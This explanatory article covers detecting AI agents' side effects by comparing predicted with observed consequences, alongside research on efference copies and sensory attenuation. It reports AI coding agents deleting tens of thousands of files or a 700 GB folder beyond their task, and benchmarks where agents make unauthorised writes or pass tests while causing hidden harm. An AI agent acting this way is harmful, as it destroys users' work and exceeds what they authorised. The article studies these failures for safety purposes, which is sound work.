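# Detecting unintended side effects by comparing predicted and observed consequences of actions

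## What does it mean to detect a side effect by comparing prediction with observation?

An AI agent is a program or robot that chooses actions to reach a goal somebody has given it. Its actions usually also change things the goal doesn't specify. A robot crossing a room might break a vase, or a program tidying a disk might delete a file somebody still needs. AI safety researchers call these extra changes side effects. Most of their work on side effects aims at agents that plan or learn to cause fewer harmful ones, rather than at detection. Many agents can predict what an action will do. To detect side effects, such an agent can store its prediction, act, and compare the prediction with what it observes. If they differ, the action may have done something nobody foresaw.

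Engineers have compared plans with results since at least the early 1970s, mainly to check whether a plan is still on course. Using this comparison to look for side effects is newer and much less developed. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise's position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) suggested it to researchers in symbolic planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions over explicit lists of facts. One item in the paper's closing list proposed monitoring which side effects "might occur or had occurred", as well as whether the goal is still achievable. Most of the evidence since then comes from studies of parts of the method, such as how well agents predict or whether they notice surprises, so conclusions about the whole method are mostly inferences from those studies.

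### Side effects and negative side effects

Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change in the real world that executing a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Slightly earlier, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) had defined side effects as changes to the state, assuming that the planner's model of the state was accurate. The newer definition drops that assumption, so it includes side effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict. Detection requires this, because if the model were accurate by definition, the agent could work out every side effect from its plan and would have nothing left to discover.

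The definition also requires that the plan *cause* the change, which rules out changes that happened in the meantime for other reasons. It includes side effects that are harmful, harmless or good.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) uses the term "negative side effects" for the harmful kind. These are undesired effects of an agent's actions, beyond the intended ones, that occur when the agent works in the open world, meaning in settings its designers could not describe completely in advance. One example in the paper is a self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks pedestrians. The car is driving optimally according to a model that includes travel time but not wet pedestrians. Soaking them is a side effect because the car caused it and the car's goal did not mention it. Whether that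 side effect is negative also depends on what people want, which cannot be determined by measuring the physical effects alone.

### The forward model and the prediction error

A forward model takes the current state and an action and predicts what follows. In planning it usually appears as a transition function, δ(*s*, *a*), which maps a state *s* and an action *a* to the next state. STRIPS, a standard planning notation that Klassen and colleagues use, treats a state as the set of facts that are currently true. Each action carries a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes, and the prediction is

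δ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* without the facts that *a* deletes) together with the facts that *a* adds.

Planners assume that all facts stay as they were except those an action is specified to change. This frame assumption is important for detecting side effects because it amounts to a prediction that nothing else will change. A forward model that an agent learns from data is usually called a world model.

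The prediction error is the difference between the result and the forecast:

*e* = observed − predicted.

When predictions and observations are numbers, the agent compares them by subtraction. When they are sets of facts, the difference consists of the facts the agent observed but did not predict and those it predicted but did not observe.

Suppose a user tells an agent to free 10 GB of disk space, and the agent plans to delete a cache, a store of temporary files that programs keep so they can run faster. The agent predicts that this will free 10 GB and that some users will have to log in again, because the cache holds their sessions. After deleting the cache, it observes that those users do have to log in again, but that the disk has 14 GB of new free space. The agent doesn't know why the deletion freed an extra 4 GB. It also doesn't know that a colleague's job will fail tomorrow because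 the deletion removed a file the job needs.

For disk space, *e* = 14 − 10 = 4 GB, and for the logins, *e* = 0. For the colleague's job, *e* can't be computed because the agent has no observation to compare with any forecast.

A case from September 2026 has the same arithmetic on a larger scale. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a test copy of a software project and leave the live files alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk. The agent took them for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (2026). The counts appear in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), whose title means "I broke something": about 55,550 files deleted, of which about 7,300 were due to go anyway.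 Had the agent written down 7,300 as its forecast, the subtraction would have given an error of roughly 48,000 files. (Both outlets relay TechRadar's coverage of the developer's own account, so the figures rest on one person's report.)

### Intended, predicted and observed

The intention is what the user asked for. The prediction is what the agent thinks the action will do, whether or not the user wants it. The observation is what the agent, or a separate monitor, records afterwards. People easily confuse the three, and so do language models when they write about their plans. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) addresses this by filtering the text. Its instructions for comparing predicted with actual states keep flat statements such as "I am holding X" and discard sentences such as "I will check for a pear", which it treats as thoughts that predict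 nothing about the state.

Comparing intention with prediction needs no action at all. Klassen and colleagues do this in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. For a plan π that starts from the facts *I* and aims at the goal *G*, a fact *f* is a side effect if

*f* ∈ δ(*I*, π), *f* ∉ *I* and *f* ∉ *G*.

In words, *f* holds after the plan, did not hold before it, and is not part of the goal. A fact that held before the plan and no longer holds is also a side effect. The planner computes δ(*I*, π) from its model, so the test finds only the side effects that the model can predict. In the disk example, it finds the logins. A predictive guardrail, which forecasts an action's consequences and may block the action before it runs, relies on the same kind of prediction.

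Comparing prediction with observation detects surprises. It flags the extra 4 GB but does not flag the logins, because the agent expected them. The comparison doesn't take the goal into account, so a surprise may not involve a side effect. If the deletion had freed only 6 GB instead of the predicted 10 GB, the error would be −4 GB and the problem would be an unfinished task.

Comparing intention with observation finds unrequested changes, foreseen or not. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this comparison to agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. It defines "collateral damage" as the writes the agent made minus those the user authorised, with a small allowance for bookkeeping. Over 2,211 runs, covering 11 language models and 201 tasks, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that met the goal contained at least one unauthorised write. Ambiguous requests account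 for much of this, because the rules for those tasks forbid any write before the agent has asked for clarification. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal contained an unauthorised write.

That measure captures authorisation directly and harm only indirectly. It covers only the agent's own writes, so it is clear who made each change, but the later effects of those changes are left out. In the disk example, it would cover the deletion but not what happened to the colleague's job.

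An intention-based check also has to look beyond the request itself, because a user who wants a flight booked doesn't list everything that should stay out of the shopping cart. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes this point about scoring rubrics, which describe a good run in advance and therefore often miss unsolicited extras. Its solution is to check the record of the agent's actions in a separate pass.

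### Four cases in one deletion

The disk example contains four situations that a detector must handle. Two of them involve the same 4 GB, because the agent cannot yet tell which of the two it is in.

| Case | In the disk example | Prediction error | Side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen but unrequested | Users have to log in again | None | Yes |
| Unforeseen and visible | 4 GB of extra free space, if the deletion freed it | +4 GB | Yes |
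| Unforeseen and unseen | A colleague's job will fail tomorrow | None | Yes, a harmful one |
| Change with another cause | 4 GB of extra free space, if some other program freed it | +4 GB | No; a false lead |

As the forward model becomes more accurate, more side effects fall into the first row, where they are missed because prediction and observation match. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a set of coding tasks with hidden tests for both success and harm, includes an example. The user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same content twice. The agent's script appends the content and then empties the source file, which the user never asked it to touch. The agent commented in the script that this command was there to avoid re-appending, so it very probably knew what the command would do. In that case, comparing prediction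 with observation would have found nothing, while comparing the outcome with the request would have revealed the side effect immediately.

In the second row the method works as hoped, but the agent still has to find the cause of the error. The cache may have grown since the agent measured it, or the deletion may have reached files outside the cache, as it did in the junctions case. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) lists five candidate causes of a mismatch, including a bad forecast and an unknown side effect or hidden rule. Investigating the error can also reveal damage that the agent had not observed. If the colleague's file was among the extra 4 GB, an agent that looked into the surplus might discover before tomorrow that the file was missing.

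The third row is the most worrying because nothing in the agent's data indicates the effect. An effect can go unseen because it has not happened yet, or because the tool that carried out the action reports little more than "success". The same harness includes a warning to its checking model that sparse feedback does not prove that nothing else changed, and that prediction and observation can agree because both omit the same fact.

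*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) describes side effects that cannot be seen directly because they are changes in what people know or believe. In one of its simulations, a robot cooks in a kitchen with a wet floor and a warning sign. A robot with an ordinary reward takes the shorter route and knocks over the sign, and the next person, who cannot see that the floor is wet, slips. The robot observes everything physical in the kitchen, but its state description does not include the person's belief that the floor is dry. In a 2023 talk of the same title, McIlraith said that people can observe and respond to physical side effects, whereas changes in belief are much harder to predict and detect.

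The fourth row produces false alarms. Classical planning avoids them because its standard assumptions exclude other actors and outside events, so every change must come from the plan. On a shared server, however, another program may clear its logs in the same minute, and the disk will show the same 14 GB. Klassen and colleagues quote a warning about a related problem from a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, that an agent penalised for any departure from the initial state would resist every source of change, including nature and other agents. To tell the second row from the fourth, an agent needs some estimate of what would have happened under the null action, that is, if it had done nothing.

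### Observing a change and recognising it as undesirable

If the agent establishes that its deletion freed the extra 4 GB, it has found a side effect but has not determined whether anyone minds. Saisubramanian and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a robot that scratches a wall. The robot may detect the scratch but, without information that scratches are unwelcome, keep making them.

A cleanup went wrong in August 2026 after the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Anthropic's Claude for a script to clear out the temporary files that other agents leave behind. During a safety test of the script, Claude deleted Guillemot's entire 700 GB data folder, including a week's work, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (2026). Comparing the freed space with a sensible forecast would have produced a huge error, but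 in the direction the user wanted, since he had asked for more space. To tell whether the missing data mattered to anyone, the agent needs to know whose files they were as well as the size and sign of the error.

Klassen and colleagues offer one way to supply this missing knowledge. They define a *goal side effect* as a goal that another agent could have reached before the plan but can no longer reach after it. The colleague's failed job fits this definition. In their own example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every cell of the map it touches, and animals cannot cross those cells afterwards. If the truck takes the direct route, it cuts off all three goals that the beaver and the raccoon might have, but only one if it takes a route on which it stops to clean up some of the oil. The definition is precise, but it requires a list of other agents' possible goals, which the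 researchers wrote by hand in these experiments. Whether an outcome is good or bad also depends on whose goals are on the list. If a robot ends its task still holding the screwdriver, that is good for the robot but bad for anyone else who needs one.

Saisubramanian and colleagues note that when people give feedback, it may be enough for the agent to observe the conditions that trigger the bad effect. An agent that must identify negative side effects on its own needs much broader knowledge of the world.

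### Effects the model has no word for

Both steps assume that the change can show up in the comparison. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen and colleagues distinguish two defects in a model. In the first, the model represents the right facts but is wrong about how actions change them. For example, it might represent live files but wrongly predict that a deletion will leave them in place. Prediction error works well for detecting this defect, because the forecast includes the files and observation shows that they are gone.

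The other model has no way to represent the effect. If the truck model has no facts about oil, the planner predicts a truck at the factory and observes one there, so *e* is zero even as the oil spreads. This holds even if a camera on the truck films the oil, as long as the images are translated into the planner's facts before the comparison. The comparison protocol in *Aligning Agentic World Models* has a similar gap. Its instructions count the prediction and the actual state as a match by default if they have no objects in common and no implicit conflict turns up, so a forecast about the cache would match an observation about a colleague's calendar.

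Hand-built planning models are especially prone to this because their builders tend to include only what the task needs. Klassen and colleagues see some hope in learned, general-purpose models, which may have very large vocabularies, and they urge researchers to learn more of an action's effects than those relevant to one objective. A richer vocabulary probably makes detection harder, though. Each additional fact is another place where prediction and observation can disagree for trivial reasons, and somebody then has to decide how large a disagreement should trigger an alarm.

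### Properties that make detection easier or harder

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties. Four of them affect which side effects can be detected by comparing prediction with observation, or how useful it is to detect them.

*Observability* depends on the agent's sensors and state representation, and it can be full, partial or absent. In some earlier work, the agent may be unable to observe the effect itself and learn of the harm only through an external penalty, which relies on someone else's observation.

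*Reversibility* matters because the comparison comes after the act, when some effects, such as a mark on a wall, can be undone and others, such as a broken vase, cannot. In the junctions case, the whole deletion took under two minutes and also destroyed the project's stored file history, so even a perfect alarm at the end would have come too late. In a similar report from 2025, recorded as *Incident 1433* in the AI Incident Database, a user said that Google's coding tool Antigravity had deleted the whole D: drive while clearing a project cache, and that recovery largely failed. For this reason, *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing the state of agents, treats the ability to roll back after a mistake as a condition of running agents safely. Late detection can still lead to the damage being undone if rollback is possible, but otherwise it can at best prevent a repeat.

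Both low and high *frequency* can hinder detection. A rare effect gives an agent few errors to learn from, and how rare it is depends on the place. A robot that dirties rugs by pushing boxes over them seldom does so in most homes but does so constantly in a home full of rugs. A common effect can stop producing errors if the agent keeps updating its forward model. After enough deletions, the model will predict the extra 4 GB and the error will disappear, but the side effect will continue, having moved from the second row of the table to the first. This follows from the definitions, not from an experiment.

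The fourth property, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call *exclusivity*, is whether the side effect prevents the agent from completing its task. Side effects that do are relatively easy to identify because the failed task prompts someone to investigate. Most research concerns the others. In VeriHarm-Bench, frontier coding agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without triggering the harm that the hidden test looked for. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks on which some agent had already both succeeded and done the harm, so these figures do not estimate how often ordinary work goes wrong. They do show that passing a task's test is little evidence that the agent left the rest of the disk unharmed.

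## How does the nervous system compare predicted and actual sensation?

In the disk example, the agent could not tell whether its own deletion or another program had freed the extra 4 GB. Animals have the same difficulty whenever they move. When a person's eyes turn to the right, the image of the room sweeps to the left across the retina, just as it would if the room had turned instead. The receptors in the eye respond identically in both cases, so the nervous system needs other information to tell them apart. The obvious candidate is the command that moved the eyes.

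Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, turned this idea into a theory. They called the sensory input that an animal's own action causes *reafference*, and the input that anything else causes *exafference*. They proposed that the brain keeps a copy of each motor command, the *efference copy*, and uses it to subtract the reafference from the total input. The remainder is the exafference, which carries information about the outside world. Physiologists at the time mostly studied reflexes, in which a stimulus produces a response. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt instead asked how an action affects the senses, which they called "a complete reversal of the usual way of looking at the system" (quoted in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*).

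### The fly with its head turned

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's best-known experiment used the hoverfly *Eristalis*. When a fly's surroundings rotate, a reflex turns the fly with them, which stabilises what it sees. They placed a fly inside a cylinder with vertical black and white stripes. The fly followed the cylinder closely when they rotated it, and turned freely when they left it still, although each turn swept the stripes across its eyes much as a rotating cylinder would. If the reflex had responded to this sweep, it would have turned the fly back.

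The reflex appears to stay active during voluntary turns. The researchers tested this by twisting the fly's head 180 degrees around the long axis of its body, which reverses left and right in the visual motion. If the brain switched the reflex off during voluntary turns, the twist would not affect them. But as soon as the fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling.

Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, explain the circling. When a normal fly turns left, it sees the stripes move right. The efference copy of the command cancels this motion, so the reflex has nothing to respond to. If the fly's head is twisted, the same turn makes the stripes appear to move left. The efference copy still compensates for rightward motion, so it strengthens the leftward signal instead of cancelling it. The reflex responds to what looks like a strong leftward rotation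 of the surroundings by turning the fly further left, which produces still more leftward motion.

The explanation is elegant, but the experiment does not prove it. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, point out that Mittelstaedt himself noticed the gap a year later. The fly might simply add a turning command to a reflex that stays on all the time, with no copy of anything. Some toy arithmetic shows why the circling cannot decide between the two accounts. Suppose the fly commands a turn of 30 degrees per second, and the reflex counteracts half of any rotation that the eyes report. The actual speed ω then settles at these values:

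| | Normal head | Twisted head |
|---|---|---|
| No efference copy | ω = 30 − 0.5ω, so ω = 20 | ω = 30 + 0.5ω, so ω = 60 |
| With efference copy | ω = 30 − 0.5(ω − 30), so ω = 30 | ω = 30 + 0.5(ω + 30), so ω = 90 |

On both accounts, the twisted head makes the fly turn too fast, and if the reflex is strong enough, the speed never settles. They differ in the left-hand column, because without an efference copy the reflex holds back the turn even in a normal fly.

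Heisenberg and Wolf found better evidence in the fruit fly *Drosophila*. They glued flies to a meter that measured how hard the flies tried to turn, and they controlled the scenery around them. The flies produced bursts of turning force that each lasted about half a second. During a burst, a fly did not respond if the scenery moved the way its own turn would have made it move. If the scenery moved the opposite way, the fly made a fast, vigorous turn. Because the flies responded differently to the two directions, they must have been able to see during the burst. Heisenberg and Wolf therefore concluded that an efference copy suppresses the response only to motion in the expected direction.

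Recordings from single neurons in fruit flies support the idea that the nervous system predicts the visual motion caused by the animal's own turns. Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, recorded from nine types of motion-sensitive cell that drive the gaze-stabilizing reflex and found that they receive motor-related signals during rapid turns. According to Campbell, Lin and Krapp (2025), in *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*, the signal to each cell scales with the visual motion that the turn should cause the cell to detect. The signal is absent when the fly is only correcting for an outside disturbance. Nobody yet knows where the fly's brain generates the signal, and it may not be a literal copy of the motor command.

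### Corollary discharge

The American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry reached a similar idea in the same year, working with swellfish. Sperry rotated one of the fish's eyes by 180 degrees and covered the other, and the fish swam in circles. Removing the balance organs or various parts of the brain made no difference, but the circling stopped when Sperry removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry proposed that a by-product of the motor command reaches this visual centre, and named this by-product *corollary discharge*.

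Many researchers use "corollary discharge" and "efference copy" interchangeably, but Fukutomi and Carlson distinguish them. A corollary discharge is any signal from the motor system that affects how the brain processes sensation. It may simply weaken or block a sensory pathway. An efference copy, in the strict sense, carries a "negative image" of the expected sensation, which cancels that sensation and leaves the rest of the sensory input.

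Whether the nervous system blocks sensation or subtracts a prediction from it affects its ability to detect anything unexpected. In the crayfish, a signal from the circuit that flips the tail blocks touch input at its first relay, so the animal's escape movement doesn't set off another escape. This requires no prediction of what the touch will feel like, but it can also hide touches from outside while it lasts. Subtracting the predicted sensation lets outside touches through if the prediction is accurate.

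Demonstrating either kind of signal takes care because movement also produces sensory feedback from muscles and joints, which could have the same effect. Researchers usually avoid this problem by preventing the movement while letting the brain issue the command. In restrained crickets, for example, researchers recorded bursts in a leg nerve that would normally have moved the leg. At the same moments, a neuron that responds to air currents was inhibited. Because the leg was not moving, the inhibition must have come from the command.

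### From a goal to a prediction error

In the 1990s, Chris Miall, Daniel Wolpert, Chris Frith and others built these ideas into the comparator model, a general account of voluntary movement. For example, a person might want to move a hand 30 cm to a cup.

The goal gives the desired state, in which the hand is at the cup, and the brain estimates the hand's current state from the senses. An *inverse model* works backwards from these two states to a motor command that should take the hand from the current state to the desired one. The command goes to the muscles, and an efference copy of it goes to a forward model, which works in the opposite direction and predicts the command's consequences. Miall and Wolpert's *Forward models for physiological motor control* describes a version that predicts the state of the motor system after a motor command. From the predicted state, the brain derives the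 sensations that the movement should cause, and the comparator compares them with the sensations that arrive.

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes three comparisons among the desired, predicted and actual states. For example, if the forward model predicts a reach of 27 cm and the hand travels 25 cm, the predicted and actual states differ by 2 cm.

| Comparison | In the reach | What it is for |
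|---|---|---|
| Desired with predicted | 3 cm short | Correcting the command early, before the hand has gone wrong |
| Desired with actual | 5 cm short | Issuing further commands until the hand arrives |
| Predicted with actual | 2 cm less than forecast | Cancelling expected sensations, improving the forward model and, in later versions, producing the sense of agency |

These pairs correspond to intention, prediction and observation in the disk example. Only the third gives a prediction error in the sense used here, *e* = 25 − 27 = −2 cm. If the forward model predicted that a reach would miss the cup, the miss produces no prediction error. A reach that ends at the cup can still produce a large one if a knock on the elbow happened to push the hand toward it.

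A system could work with the second comparison alone, but slowly, because it could not correct a mistake until sensory feedback arrived. In *Internal models in the cerebellum*, Wolpert, Miall and Kawato describe overcoming this delay as one of the main uses of a forward model. Campbell and colleagues measured the benefit by simulating controllers on 36 systems with different dynamics and sensor delays. An ordinary feedback controller took an average of 0.79 seconds to settle in a new position with no sensor delay, and 1.18 seconds with a 100-millisecond delay. A controller modelled on the insect, which cancels the expected sensor response and uses feedback to correct the rest, took 0.20 seconds.

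The improvement applied only to changes that the controller intended. With the same feedback component, all the designs coped equally well with outside disturbances, because a controller can't respond to a disturbance until it reaches the sensors. The insect-like design's prediction also differs somewhat from the comparator model's, because it is based on the desired change rather than a copy of the motor command.

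The cerebellum, a densely folded structure at the back of the head, is the leading candidate for where the brain makes this comparison. It receives copies of motor commands as well as feedback from the body. Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea (2021), in *The Forward Model*, argue that it detects mismatches between predicted and actual sensation and sends the error to other brain areas, though they present their diagram of the loops involved as hypothetical.

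### How the forward model is learned

Animals grow, tire and pick up tools, so a fixed forward model would soon make bad predictions. Mormyrids, African fish that produce brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail, show most clearly how a nervous system keeps its predictions up to date. A mormyrid uses the pulses to communicate and to sense nearby objects. It also has a separate, passive sense that detects the weak electric fields of other animals, such as worms, and its own pulses interfere with this sense.

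Fukutomi and Carlson explain that these fish suit the experiment unusually well because each motor command produces exactly one pulse, and because researchers can immobilise a fish and silence its electric organ, keep recording the commands, and supply an artificial pulse with any shape and timing.

In the early 1980s, the neuroscientist Curtis Bell delivered an electric stimulus each time the silenced fish issued a command. Cells in the passive system responded to the stimulus at first, but the response faded over some minutes of pairing. When Bell turned the stimulus off, the command alone produced the opposite response, so a cell that the stimulus had excited now fell quiet. The brain had learned a negative image of the stimulus. Later experiments traced the learning to synapses that carry command-related signals and weaken when they are active just before the cell fires.

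A simplified version of the rule shows why it settles on the right answer. Let *s* be the cell's response to the stimulus and *p* the learned contribution of the command, which starts at zero. What remains after cancellation is

*r* = *s* + *p*,

and after each pulse *p* changes by −η*r*, where η is a small learning rate. After *n* pulses the remainder is *s*(1 − η)ⁿ. If η is 1%, about 37% of the response remains after 100 pulses and less than 1% after 500. By then *p* is almost exactly −*s*.

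Because this rule depends only on timing, it would cancel an outside stimulus just as thoroughly if that stimulus followed every pulse at the same interval. A learned negative image therefore removes whatever regularly follows the command, which is usually, but not always, what the command causes.

People seem to calibrate their forward models in a similar way. *Error correction, sensory prediction, and adaptation in motor control* reviews evidence that learning from sensory prediction errors keeps the models accurate. A 2006 experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer separated these errors from failure at the task. Participants moved a cursor whose path had been rotated by 45 degrees. When told to compensate by aiming at a neighbouring marker, they hit the target at once, so the desired and actual results agreed. With practice, though, their reaches drifted away from the target, probably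 because they still expected the cursor to go where they had aimed. The prediction error persisted, and their motor systems kept correcting it even though this made the reaches less accurate.

### Tickling and force matching

If the brain subtracts what it predicts, sensations people cause themselves should feel weaker than identical sensations from outside. Researchers call this sensory attenuation. For example, people can hardly tickle themselves.

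In the late 1990s, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith tested the idea with robots. Participants rated the stroking of soft foam on their right palm as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant when they produced it themselves than when a robot did. The researchers then linked two robots, so that when participants moved one with their left hand, the other reproduced the movement with the foam on their right palm after a delay of 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Participants caused the touch in every condition, yet they rated it as more tickly as the delay grew from 0 to 200 milliseconds. *Why can't you tickle yourself?* (2000) interprets such results as evidence that the brain uses a forward model and attenuates feedback less the further it departs from the prediction.

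Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues (2003) measured attenuation with forces instead of ratings. A small motor pressed on the participant's finger, and the participant then tried to reproduce the force. When participants pressed on the finger directly with the other hand, they consistently pushed too hard, as if their own push felt weaker than it was. (When two people take turns, the same bias can make the force escalate.) When participants used a joystick that controlled the motor, they came close to the correct force. They caused the pressure in both cases, but a forward model can explain the difference, because long experience links pressing with a hand to the feeling it produces, whereas the joystick's effect on the finger is unfamiliar.

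### Does prediction cause the attenuation?

Both experiments fit the comparator model, but they don't establish that a prediction by the motor system causes the attenuation. Stenner, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Subliminal action priming modulates the perceived intensity of sensory action consequences*, object that most earlier studies changed more than the motor command. Those studies compared moving with not moving, or altered the timing or the pairing of action and stimulus. Any of these changes can also affect how predictable the stimulus is in general, without involving the motor system, just as thunder is predictable after lightning.

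Their own experiment held the relation between action and stimulus constant. Sixteen volunteers pressed a left or right button to match an arrow, and a tone followed 50 milliseconds later. A second tone came 1.1 seconds after the first, and the volunteers said which was louder. Before each arrow, another arrow appeared for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for most of them to identify, and the researchers excluded the three who could. When the hidden arrow pointed the same way as the visible one, participants were more likely to judge the first tone softer. The tone was equally predictable in both conditions, so something in the preparation of the action must have influenced the judgement. This supports a motor contribution to attenuation and fits less easily with the idea that the accuracy of a prediction determines the strength of the sensation.

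A more direct challenge came from Emily Thomas and colleagues in 2022. Their participants moved a finger of one hand and felt a force on a finger of the other. As in earlier work, the force felt weaker than one that arrived without movement. But when the moving finger no longer touched anything, the force felt *stronger* than one that arrived without movement. In further experiments, the researchers taught participants which touch to expect from each movement, and expected touches felt more intense than unexpected ones. If this holds generally, part of what looks like cancellation may come from feeling two touches at once. This could also explain force-matching results, because the finger that presses feels a touch too.

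Nezu, Fujino and colleagues (2026), in *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, accept that prediction contributes to attenuation. They note that expectation and after-the-fact interpretation may also contribute, and they caution against treating attenuation as evidence of a single process. The negative images in electric fish and the drifting cursor both show that nervous systems learn from prediction errors, whether or not a correct prediction makes a sensation feel weaker.

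### From motor control to the sense of agency

Frith, Blakemore and others extended the comparator from controlling movement to explaining the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its effects. In the extended model, a match between predicted and actual sensation produces a sense of agency, and a mismatch reduces or removes it. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, hold that only some parts of the internal representations involved reach awareness, so much of the comparison would go unnoticed. They trace several disorders to faults in particular parts.

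Experiments with distorted feedback support the extension. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews studies in which participants moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand. When the experimenters rotated the hand's path or delayed it, participants were more likely to attribute the movement to someone else, and larger rotations strengthened this effect.

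This kind of comparison can produce a sense of agency only after the feedback has arrived, but Chambon and colleagues report that some of it arises earlier. In an experiment with hidden arrows like Stenner's, each button press made a coloured patch appear. Participants felt more in control of the colour when the hidden arrow had agreed with their action, although they could not predict the colour from the action they chose. Agreeing arrows normally make people faster, but participants still felt more in control in a follow-up where the timing was changed so that agreeing arrows slowed them down and led to more errors. This suggests that they were not judging control by their own speed. Choosing the action easily seems to have been enough to make them feel more in control. That feeling was an illusion, since their actual control over the colours was the same whether or not the arrow agreed.

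Results like these led Moore and others to propose that the brain combines several cues to agency and gives more weight to the reliable ones. In one experiment that Moore describes, participants pressed a key that sometimes produced a tone. The experiment measured intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. When the tone was very likely, participants perceived the key press as later, closer to the expected tone, even on trials where no tone came. When the tone was unlikely, this shift appeared only if the tone sounded. Participants evidently relied more on prediction when it was dependable and on the observed tone when it was not.

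Moore also separates the *feeling* of agency, which arises without reflection, from the *judgement* of agency, which draws on beliefs and context. The two can differ when someone alone in a room does something and gets a completely unexpected result. Because the prediction error is large, the result may not feel like their doing, but they may still conclude that they caused it because nobody else was there.

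## Where does this comparison fail in people?

Sometimes the comparison misleads people, or they are unaware of it, and they give a confident but wrong account of what they did. Five such failures have plausible counterparts in software, but these counterparts are inferences because the experiments all involved people.

### Pushes that feel too weak

When two children trade blows, each often insists that the other hit harder. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues suggest that both may be reporting what they felt. Besides the force-matching test with the joystick, they ran a tit-for-tat experiment with six pairs of people. Each person rested a finger in a mould, under a lever that measured force. A motor pressed one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of five sheets of paper. The partners then took turns pressing on each other's fingers, each told to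 apply the same force they had just felt. Neither knew the other's instructions.

The force grew by an average of 38% per turn. At that rate, a starting force of 0.25 newtons reaches about 3.3 newtons after eight turns (0.25 × 1.38⁸), a 13-fold increase. Shergill and colleagues attribute the growth to sensory attenuation, which in their data made a self-generated force feel about half as strong.

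In a larger dataset, the reduction was 38%. In *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) analysed force matching by 121 people to test whether the brain subtracts a fixed amount from a self-made force or divides it. Division fitted the data much better. A force that people pressed directly had to be 1.61 times as strong as one they set with a slider to feel the same. In another dataset, this factor was 1.45 for young adults and 1.97 for older ones.

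Valè and colleagues also tested whether touch in the pressing finger, rather than prediction, dulls feeling in the other. In one dataset, the apparatus halved, preserved or doubled the force it passed from one finger to the other, so the pressing finger had to press much harder in some conditions. The factor barely changed (1.18, 1.20 and 1.19). This is evidence against the touch explanation, but the pressing finger always touched something, so the test doesn't show what happens when it touches nothing, as in the experiment by Thomas and colleagues.

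In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016) found that the tit-for-tat does not escalate without limit, as it would if attenuation were the only influence. Sixteen pairs, separated by a curtain, started at forces between 2 and 10 newtons, and their forces converged, in one sample pair to between 2 and 3 newtons. People who used one finger both to feel and to reproduce a robot's force pressed too hard below about 2 newtons and too softly above it. The 2003 pairs started well below that level, so they had room to escalate. When partners faced each other, 22 of 30 pressed much too softly and the force died away. The bias is real, but whether it leads to escalation depends on the setting.

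A software monitor that discounted expected effects in the same way would presumably miss part of the agent's total impact. For example, it might leave the agent's own predicted traffic out when measuring the load on a shared server.

### Corrections that people don't notice

In 1963 the psychologist Torsten Ingemann Nielsen asked people to follow a straight line with a pen, then secretly inserted a mirror so that they saw somebody else's hand in place of their own. While both hands followed the line, participants thought the other hand was theirs and felt in control of it. When the other hand curved to the right, they still thought it was theirs but felt that it was moving against their will. Their real hand drifted left to compensate.

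Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) measured this kind of correction in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*. Participants drew lines straight ahead on a tablet while a mirror hid the hand and showed the line, which a computer sometimes turned by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. They steered the hand the other way, so that the line looked straight. When asked afterwards where the hand had gone, they grossly underestimated the deviation, and nine of the 13 got its direction wrong. They also did poorly when they answered by drawing the movement with their eyes closed.

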